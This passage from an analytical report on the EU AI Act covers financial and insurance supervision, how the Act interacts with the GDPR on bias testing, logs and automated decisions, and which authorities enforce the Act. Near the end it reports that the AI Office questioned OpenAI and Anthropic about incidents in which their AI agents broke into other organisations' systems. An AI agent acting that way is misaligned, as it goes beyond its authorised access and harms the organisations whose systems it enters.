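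This reduces the gap left by Annex III without requiring a new law. An insurer can use one set of procedures for all its AI and add the formal AI Act steps for life and health products. But an opinion addressed to supervisors is weaker than a regulation, and a customer who pays too much for car insurance because of a biased model cannot rely on Article 10.

The 2026 postponement delayed the AI Act's duties for life and health insurance pricing until December 2027. Read literally, EIOPA's opinion applies now to car insurance but not to life and health pricing. For more than a year, the uses that lawmakers consider most dangerous therefore have less specific AI guidance than the others. Solvency II and the rules on selling insurance still apply to life and health models, so supervisors could reasonably expect these models to meet the opinion's standards in the meantime. EIOPA could remove any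 doubt by explicitly encouraging supervisors to do so.

### Who supervises a large bank's AI?

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the solvency of the euro area's largest banks, but a national authority is responsible for market surveillance under the AI Act, a split that smaller banks do not face. In its March opinion, the ECB wrote that its mandate covers only prudential supervision, meaning the safety and soundness of banks, and that it does not need to apply the AI Act. It also wrote that prudential supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the Act.

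That creates a problem for the concessions on quality management and monitoring. A large bank satisfies these duties by following financial governance rules, and the ECB checks whether it does. ECB inspectors ask whether poor governance could cost the bank money. The national authority responsible for rights under the AI Act may accept the bank's governance because financial law already covers it. Each could reasonably assume that the other has checked whether the bank's procedures would catch discrimination.

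National market surveillance authorities that supervise banks should report any relevant findings to the European Central Bank (ECB), but the AI Act gives the ECB no explicit legal basis for sending information back. Suppose ECB inspectors checking a capital model find that a bank has mislabelled the loan histories of thousands of immigrants. The bank may have used the same data to train its lending score, but strict duties of professional secrecy could prevent the inspectors from telling the national authority. The ECB asked for a clear power to share such findings when necessary. It also wanted the reporting duty to cover market surveillance authorities that are not banking supervisors, since Article 74(7) allows member states to choose such authorities.

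The European Parliament and Council did neither. Their 2026 amendment left Article 74 unchanged, although they were fixing the rules on cooperation with equality bodies at the same time. The duty to consult from the Facebook case may help, but it does not remove professional secrecy.

In February 2024, a policy-maker warned that the Commission's new role under the Act could conflict with the ECB's rules on model risk (Clancy, 2024, *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*). The amendment eases that concern by keeping the credit-scoring systems that banks provide out of the AI Office's exclusive control, so the main division is between the ECB and national authorities.

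National arrangements will vary. *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* (Colliander, 2026) describes a Swedish proposal to share supervision while the country's financial supervisor prepares to examine banks' AI. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, also wants to monitor banks' use of AI more closely, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use* (2026). BaFin handles both solvency and consumer protection, so it should be able to combine the two kinds of expertise more easily than countries with separate authorities can.

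### Can financial supervisors enforce non-discrimination?

Prudential supervisors know how to test models, and many of those skills transfer. Someone who can check whether a model works worse for mortgages than for car loans can also check whether it works worse for women than for men. But a mistake that is harmless to a bank can be seriously unfair to its customers.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, 1,000 of them from recent immigrants with short credit histories. 4% of each group would default, but the bank's model predicts 10% for the immigrants and 4% for the other applicants. Across all applicants it predicts 4.6%, slightly above the true rate, so it errs on the safe side for the bank's solvency. If the bank refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, it will turn away many immigrants who would have repaid. It will never see them repay, so its records won't reveal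 the mistake.

A good validator might notice the overestimate, which is losing the bank profitable customers. But capital rules mainly guard against underestimates, and they even require banks to add a margin of caution when data are poor. An authority responsible for non-discrimination would have to ask for results by group and treat the unnecessary refusals as a harm in themselves.

The Act allows member states to give this work to authorities other than prudential specialists. Recital 158, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists authorities for consumer credit, mortgages and insurance sales alongside those for bank capital. In a country with separate supervisors, an authority that already handles complaints about unfair lending is a better choice for credit scoring than one that mainly studies balance sheets. It would still need access to statisticians who understand the models.

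Insurance poses a further problem because insurers charge people different prices according to risk. An insurer may have good actuarial reasons to charge older customers more for life cover, but under a 2011 judgment of the EU's top court it cannot charge men and women different premiums, even where their average risks differ. A statistically accurate price can therefore be unlawful, so the supervisor has to know equality law or work with an equality body that does. The 2026 amendment makes such cooperation easier by requiring market surveillance authorities and equality bodies to assist each other and exchange information where necessary.

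## Where do the AI Act and data protection law pull in different directions?

The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act wherever an AI system uses data about people, while banking law and medical-device law each overlap with the Act in only one sector. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds many points of overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act, and some tension and inconsistency. The main disputes concern bias testing, record-keeping, human oversight and impact assessments. It is possible to comply with both laws in all four areas today, although this was nearly impossible for bias testing until lawmakers wrote an exception for it.

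### What Article 2(7) leaves in place

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection and privacy law applies to all personal data that companies process in connection with the Act. The Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two exceptions. The narrower one, Article 59, lets developers in regulatory sandboxes reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are building AI that serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. The other, Article 4a, covers bias testing.

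Complying with the AI Act does not by itself make a use of data lawful. A company that uses personal data to test its system still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and it cannot use a notified body's certificate as a defence against a data protection authority.

The two laws also put their main duties on different companies. Suppose a software firm sells an employer a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider and has most of the duties. The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and is normally the employer in this case. As a result, the software firm has to look for bias but often lacks the data that would reveal it.

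### Using sensitive data to find bias

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so the employer doesn't need an exception to check whether the tool treats women worse. It does need one to check for ethnic bias using applicants' ethnicity data. Explicit consent is one exception, but job applicants may not feel free to refuse. The software firm could pay volunteers instead, but they may not resemble the actual applicants.

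A made-up example shows why the data matter. Experienced recruiters review 1,000 old applications and judge 500 of the applicants qualified. The firm then counts how many of those 500 the tool would have rejected.

| Qualified applicants (invented figures) | Number | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Ethnic minority | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 500 | 70 | 14% |

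Without data on ethnicity, the firm sees only the bottom row, and 14% might look acceptable. (It should also check the opposite error, which is putting forward people who aren't qualified.)

The firm needs a fair amount of this data. If the tool wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified minority applicants, its true error rate for that group plausibly lies between about 21% and 40%, which is clearly worse than 10%. If it rejects three of only ten, the rate is still 30%, but the plausible range runs from about 7% to 65%, so the firm could not tell bias from chance. Using as little sensitive data as possible therefore has to mean using only as much as a reliable test needs.

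Article 4a permits such a test if the company meets six conditions, set out by the European Parliament and Council of the EU in the 2026 amendment:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
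- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

To meet the first condition, the software firm might start by testing the tool on synthetic applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. This would show whether names affect its output. It could miss whether the tool marks down foreign degrees or certain postcodes, so the firm could then justify using real data.

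The ban on sharing will probably cause more trouble. If the employer holds the data on ethnicity, on a strict reading it cannot send individual records to the software firm. It can run the test itself and pass on totals like those in the table. But the firm then learns that the tool is biased without being able to examine the cases of the 30 wrongly rejected people, which is how an engineer normally looks for the cause.

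### Who may now rely on Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

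Article 4a permits this wider group to process sensitive data to look for bias but expressly does not require it. This affects their legal basis under the GDPR, which requires one of the ordinary legal bases in Article 6 as well as an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider can cite its legal obligation to look for bias. A private employer that tests a tool voluntarily has no such obligation and will probably have to rely on legitimate interest.

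Lawmakers also moved the permission out of the chapter on high-risk systems, so companies have been able to use it since July 2026 without waiting for the duties to begin in December 2027. According to recital 9, the aim was to let providers prepare.

Article 4a has mostly resolved what would otherwise be close to a contradiction, leaving questions of interpretation. For example, it is unclear when a company has "corrected" a bias if it retrains its tool every three months. Each new version needs a test, but the company may have had to delete the data it used for the last test. Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, says of these rules that "the balance isn't quite right yet" (quoted in Roccia, 2026, *A view from Brussels*).

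### The joint opinion of January 2026

The Commission's draft of Article 4a was looser than the final text because it required only that the processing be "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the draft in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January. They supported extending the permission in principle, because bias in a system already in use can do more harm than testing for it, but asked lawmakers to restore the original Act's stricter standard.

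| What the EDPB and EDPS recommended | What lawmakers adopted |
|---|---|
| Allow sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" | Yes, for everyone who relies on Article 4a |
| For systems that aren't high-risk, require a sufficiently serious risk | Partly: the bias must threaten safety or rights, but there is no separate test of seriousness |
| Give examples of such systems | One example, in recital 9 |
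| Keep registering Annex III systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Yes, with fewer details |
| Keep the duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Weakened: companies must take measures to support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency | Mostly: existing generative systems got four extra months to mark their output |

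Lawmakers followed much of the advice, especially on sensitive data. The EDPB and EDPS also wrote that data protection authorities would "first and foremost" be competent to supervise processing under Article 4a. One authority may therefore judge whether the software firm looked hard enough for bias, while another judges whether it used too much data.

### Keeping records and deleting data

The GDPR allows a controller to use only the personal data it needs and requires it to delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Suppose the hiring tool rejects an applicant, who asks the employer two months later to erase everything it holds about them.

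Each law contains an exception that could give priority to the other. Under Article 17(3) of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not cover data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act, the six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The most sensible reading is that six months applies unless a data protection rule sets a specific different period, because the minimum would mean very little if the general principle of deleting data early could override it. On this reading, the employer keeps the log entries and deletes whatever it has no other reason to keep.

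The GDPR still affects what goes into the log. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the AI Act requires records that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not list the fields. The hiring tool could record the time, the software version, the score and a code for the applicant, without copying the whole CV. Six months is only the minimum retention period, so a company that keeps its logs for five years has to justify that under the GDPR.

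*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), calls the logging duties in the AI Act and the GDPR redundant. This seems overstated. The records required by Article 30 of the GDPR describe types of processing, such as recruitment, whereas the AI Act's logs record what a system did on a particular occasion. Neither can replace the other, although a good log can help a company show that it complied with both laws.

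Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. This describes where the training data came from and how the provider prepared them, but it need not contain the CVs themselves. Market surveillance authorities can also demand access to the training data, yet the Act doesn't say how long providers must keep them, which leaves the period open to interpretation. A provider that deletes the data early may struggle to answer an authority's questions, while one that keeps every CV for ten years may break the GDPR.

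The GDPR can also affect how well a dataset represents people. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, suggest that private developers define precisely what they collect, filter out some categories of data and skip websites that are structured to contain certain types of data. A developer that skips every patient forum will collect less health data, but its model may be worse at interpreting what patients say. If the model is used in a high-risk medical tool, the provider still has to show that its data are representative enough. Other suggestions in the draft, such as recording the date of each item and validating data before training, support compliance with both laws.

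Deleting someone's record from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Graux and colleagues consider it unclear how companies should handle requests for access, correction or erasure in such cases. But the GDPR would pose this problem for model developers even without the AI Act.

### Human oversight and automated decisions

Both laws provide for human involvement in important automated decisions, but the AI Act does so through the system's design and the GDPR through rules on individual decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the deployer's staff be able to override or stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case on credit scores, allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent,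 the person affected can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

An employer can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still make fully automated decisions. Suppose one supervisor watches a dashboard while a hiring tool rejects thousands of people a day. The supervisor can stop the tool or reverse a rejection, which may be adequate oversight under the AI Act. But nobody considers each applicant before the tool rejects them, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

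If a recruiter considers each applicant, the decision is no longer solely automated and falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. A recruiter who confirms 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a CV. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, such token involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself can count as the decision, so Article 22 may still apply even if a person reviews the outcome.

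In its guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EDPB also does not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system could be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably if it can have serious consequences. A job site that automatically hides vacancies from some users might therefore be making such decisions, even if it never formally refuses anyone. Targeted job advertising is also listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so both laws could apply before anyone sends in an application.

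If a person genuinely reviews the case before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant loses that article's rights to demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act partly compensates by giving people a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects them is based on the output of most types of Annex III system, even if a person made the final choice. But it gives no right to contest the decision, so a rejected applicant who wants a different result has to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination law.

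An employer can give the supervisor real control and also respect Article 22 of the GDPR, so the two laws do not contradict each other here. But it is difficult to decide how much human review is enough, and the two laws could set different standards. A reviewer with the power to override the tool might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act but use that power so rarely that the decisions remain automated under the GDPR.

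### Two impact assessments for one system

The clearest duplication is in impact assessments. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before risky uses of personal data. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
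|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller whose use of data is likely to create a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| Systems covered | Any, if they use personal data | Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Main contents | The planned processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people's rights, and the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who could suffer harm; human oversight; what to do if harm occurs |
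| Role of the authority | The controller consults the data protection authority if a high risk remains | The deployer normally sends the results to the market surveillance authority |
| Start | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

A private company that uses the hiring tool will usually need only the GDPR assessment, while a city council will probably need the fundamental rights assessment as well. Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at a conference that an organisation that needs the fundamental rights assessment will most likely need the GDPR one too, but that the reverse is not necessarily true.

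Much of the council's work would be the same for both assessments. Each has to describe what the tool does and how it could harm applicants, and the GDPR assessment already covers rights other than privacy. The AI Act also makes the GDPR assessment easier, because Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare it.

The original Article 27(4) stated only that the fundamental rights assessment should "complement" the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Under the amended version, a deployer whose GDPR assessment already meets part of Article 27 can refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office must also produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, that allows for such references.

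This reduces the writing, but the duties remain separate. The council still has to add whatever the GDPR assessment lacks, such as how often the council will use the tool. A cross-reference is of little use to a market surveillance authority that doesn't have the GDPR assessment, so the council may as well attach it. Two authorities could still read the same paragraph about discrimination and disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

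### Guidelines that keep slipping

The EDPB and the Commission have promised to answer many of these questions in joint guidelines. In November 2025, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then head of the EDPS, expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). The joint opinion of January 2026 promised them "later this year". In June, Roccia wrote that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have been published by early December.

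Pažereckaitė said the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could also let organisations combine both impact assessments in one document, which would go a little further than the cross-references in Article 27(4).

The delay is starting to matter because companies could have to design their logs and bias tests from draft guidelines. The EDPB took about a year to turn its draft guidelines on the Digital Services Act into a final text, and the joint guidelines on the Digital Markets Act have already taken longer. At that pace, a draft published in early 2027 would become final in early 2028, after the duties for hiring tools and credit scores have begun.

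### Changing the GDPR itself

The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate "digital omnibus" published on the same day as the AI omnibus, 19 November 2025. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the proposal has not become law.

The most important change for AI is a new Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that this provision would let companies rely on legitimate interest, without needing consent, to process personal data when they develop and operate AI systems and models. Many providers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed, and no court had settled the question in the Italian case against OpenAI.

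The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the text a "digital expropriation". In its view, Article 88bis would presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for data they posted decades ago, and the safeguards it mentions already apply without it. The dispute is mainly about whether the article keeps the balancing test that legitimate interest normally requires or decides the outcome in advance. Keeping the test would mainly confirm what providers do now, while deciding the outcome in advance would remove one of the main limits on training data. Either way, the article would not change the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider could find it easier to collect data and still have to prove that they are representative.

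Other parts of the Commission's proposal affect people's ability to challenge AI. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that people could request their data only for data protection purposes. A rejected applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim might then get nothing. AK Europa also objects to looser rules on automated decisions. The Council seemed to agree on that point, at least early on. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a draft compromise had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

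The EDPB and EDPS raised serious concerns about the GDPR changes in a second joint opinion in February, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's October position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change, and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

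Parliament still had no position in late October (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and its political camps were far apart earlier that month (Stroebele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). KIberblick expects a position in February 2027. The AI amendment entered into force only four months after Parliament settled its position, but lawmakers then faced a fixed August deadline. They have no such deadline for the GDPR, so companies preparing for December 2027 should plan on the current GDPR text.

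## Who supervises which AI system, and are the authorities ready?

An employer that uses a hiring tool deals with a data protection authority under the GDPR and usually with a different authority under the AI Act. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone has supervised some systems, mainly those of large AI developers and online platforms. National authorities supervise the rest, but by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had finished appointing them.

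### The national authorities

Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. If a country has several market surveillance authorities, one acts as the single point of contact.

Article 74 of the AI Act gives much of the work to existing bodies. Unless a government decides otherwise, the authority that checks medical devices or lifts also checks the AI in them, and financial supervisors check banks' credit-scoring systems. For high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, governments must choose the data protection authority or an equally independent body. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which already oversees the EU's own institutions, also supervises them under the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).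 No product authority has dealt with hiring tools or exam software, so each government must find a supervisor for them.

Article 77 also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, access to documents that the AI Act requires companies to write, though these bodies don't enforce the Act. If a rejected job applicant complains to an equality body that a hiring tool disadvantages women, the body can obtain the tool's technical documentation. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test.

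Under the amended Article 77, rights bodies send their requests for documents to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. Companies then deal with one authority instead of several. But the rights bodies now depend on how fast another authority works, and the law sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". Rights bodies keep their powers under other laws, so a data protection authority can still question a company directly under the GDPR.

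### What the AI Office supervises alone

Article 75(1), as the European Parliament and Council of the EU rewrote it, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of systems:

- Systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model.
- Systems that form, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

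The reference to corporate groups is new. Without it, a company could have avoided supervision by the AI Office by developing its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

Four exceptions leave systems with national authorities even though the same group developed the model:

- Systems related to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts, cars and machinery.
- Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic (Annex III, point 2).
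- Systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)".
- Systems for the administration of justice (Annex III, point 8).

The third exception is badly drafted. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so on a literal reading the exception would never cover the police or border authorities it names. Lawmakers presumably meant the Article 74(6) condition to apply only to banks and insurers. For them, it limits the exception to high-risk systems directly connected with financial services. If a bank developed its own general-purpose model and used it to rank job applicants, the AI Office would supervise that tool, while the financial supervisor would be responsible for a credit score built on the same model.

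None of the exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers only providers and those deployers that belong to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers. The AI Office can therefore investigate how a provider built a system while a national authority investigates how a deployer used it.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and order it to preserve data. It can also accept binding commitments, impose fines, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. When the Act requires an outside check, the AI Office is also responsible for the conformity assessments of the systems it supervises. The exceptions remove most products, so the systems assessed will mainly be biometric. The Commission must entrust the assessments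 to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The AI Office could therefore investigate a system that the Commission's own assessor had approved, whereas product law normally keeps assessment and investigation separate.

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must reply within four months and can decline if it gives reasons. National authorities have more power under the GDPR's one-stop shop, where they can object to a lead authority's draft decision and, in urgent cases, take temporary measures themselves. Article 75 gives them neither power. Central supervision prevents 27 authorities from interpreting the Act differently for the same chatbot, but if the AI Office is slow or mistaken, no other authority can step in under the Act.

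Until the high-risk duties start, the AI Office's supervision of these systems is mostly about the bans and the transparency duties.

### Five cases

The table shows who enforces the AI Act in five situations. The GDPR and sectoral law apply separately.

| Case | Who supervises the provider? | Who supervises the deployer? | What is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company offers a chatbot built on its own model | The AI Office | A national authority, unless the deployer belongs to the same group | Whether some features count as a medical device |
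| An insurer uses that chatbot | The AI Office supervises the AI company | A national authority supervises the insurer | When the insurer itself becomes a provider |
| A bank builds a credit-scoring system on another firm's model | The financial supervisor; the AI Office supervises the model's developer | The financial supervisor | Whether a fault comes from the model or the bank's work |
| A medical device runs on its maker's own model | The national device authority; the AI Office supervises the model if it is general-purpose | A national authority supervises the hospital | Which functions are "related to" the device |
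| A very large platform contains a chatbot | The AI Office | The AI Office if one group owns both; otherwise a national authority | Which services belong to the platform |

If the insurer uses the chatbot only to answer customers' questions about their policies, it is a deployer with few duties. If it sets the chatbot up to price life insurance for individuals, the chatbot has a high-risk purpose, and the insurer becomes its provider under Article 25. The financial supervisor should then take over supervision. However, Article 75(1) depends on who "developed" the system, and an insurer that has written two pages of instructions for another company's chatbot has hardly developed it. The sensible reading follows Article 25, because the insurer chose the purpose that made the system high-risk.

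Suppose the bank's scoring system gives worse results to people with foreign names. The cause could be the bank's loan records or something the model learned before the bank bought access to it. The financial supervisor can examine the bank but may be unable to get information from the model's developer. Article 75(3) lets the supervisor ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The bank is responsible for the whole system wherever the fault lies, but it may be unable to fix a model it doesn't control.

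When a social network includes a chatbot made by an unrelated company, under that company's name, supervision is split. The AI Office supervises the chatbot's maker. The network is only a deployer from a different group, so a national authority supervises it under the AI Act, while the Commission supervises it under the DSA. The recitals justify the AI Office's role in platforms by the need for coherent supervision, which this split doesn't provide. If the two companies belonged to the same group, the Commission would do all of this supervision.

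### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The platform rule got a prominent test case almost immediately, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. This category covers services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that two other services joined the strictest tier of the DSA on the same day. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

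It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function, but many conversations never involve a web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the decision as covering information retrieval but not chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure. They point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, whereas the decision on ChatGPT doesn't seem to separate the functions. They also argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system "related" to the search engine.

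This uncertainty makes little difference to who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. OpenAI developed both the chatbot and the model, so the AI Office is responsible either way. The uncertainty would matter if one of the four exceptions applied, for example if OpenAI added a feature for diagnosing skin conditions that counted as a medical device. A national device authority would supervise the feature if it were treated as a system built on OpenAI's own model, but the AI Office would supervise it if it were treated as part of a designated search engine, because the exceptions don't apply there. Article 75 has no rule for choosing between these results.

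The two laws also require overlapping work. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, written before the amendment, warned that platforms might have to prepare separate documents about the same system and that authorities might reach different conclusions. Putting the Commission in charge of both laws reduces the risk of conflicting conclusions more than the risk of duplicate paperwork. Under recital 32, the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in a very large platform. The Commission's DSA staff can ask the AI Office for its opinion on them. But the AI Office can still investigate later, so a satisfactory DSA audit doesn't protect a company from a case under the AI Act.

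*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, to divide oversight of ChatGPT between the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA would be the main law for harms from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections and children, and the AI Act would cover how OpenAI builds and trains the model. Böswald thinks the main remaining gap is between the two teams at the Commission and suggests that they develop a shared risk matrix. That would be easy to try and would probably help companies more than another set of guidelines.

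### More than a year after the deadline

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight countries.

The latest full count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act, and is dated 17 June 2026. By then, nine states had appointed both kinds of authority. Another 12 had appointed one or announced plans, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed neither. Some governments have probably made progress since then. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed its law six days before the count.

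All 27 countries had named their fundamental-rights bodies, but in countries without a market surveillance authority, an equality body had nobody to send an Article 77 request to. These countries also had no authority that could ask the AI Office to investigate a chatbot. They included the six and several of the 12, such as Germany and France, which had only draft laws.

Governments have chosen very different designs.

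| Country | Market surveillance | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 existing authorities, with a new national AI office to coordinate them | Appointed; the new office was due by 2 August |
| Germany | Mainly the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, post and energy networks | Bill before parliament |
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications, who is also the notifying authority | Appointed |

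*Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the government presented the country as one of the few that were fully ready. Ireland's design makes use of sector knowledge, since an authority that already inspects medical devices doesn't have to learn how hospitals work before it looks at their software. But few people can audit a machine-learning model, and 15 authorities will compete to hire them. A company whose system has several uses may also struggle to find out which authority is responsible, so the coordinating office is very important.

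Germany's bill would concentrate AI expertise in one agency, whose staff could notice when a hiring tool and an exam-grading system have the same flaw. The agency would have to learn about employment and education from others. Oversight would still be partly divided, because Article 74 normally leaves AI in products and finance with their existing supervisors, and the Commission's list includes 20 German fundamental-rights bodies. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline.

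A single authority is probably the only realistic choice for a small country like Cyprus. In a larger country, it seems best for sector authorities to borrow technical specialists from a central team. Ireland's AI office could become such a team if the government gives it enough engineers and doesn't limit it to arranging meetings.

Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, governments that are late in appointing authorities have until December 2027 before most of the supervisory work begins. Eight of the Act's bans, however, have applied since February 2025. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions breaks the law, but if its country has no authority, nobody there can penalise it under the AI Act. The AI Office can act only if the tool falls within Article 75(1).

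### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The unit that uses this power started with 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late September the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises. The AI Office has other units, but this is a small team for supervising the world's largest AI companies.

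Lawmakers noticed the problem but did not really solve it. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can recover the cost of an investigation from a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules, and fines go to the general EU budget. The Office can also borrow national experts and ask national authorities to carry out inspections, which is another reason the delays in member states matter.

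The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies.

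Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent the two companies questions about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

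No fine appears to have been made public by early December, which isn't surprising after four months. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". That approach suits a small team that needs the companies' help to understand their models. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

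All of this activity concerns models, for which the AI Office has separate powers. There seem to be no publicly known investigations yet under the new rules on systems, so nobody knows how well the division in Article 75(1) works in practice.

### When can two authorities punish the same conduct?

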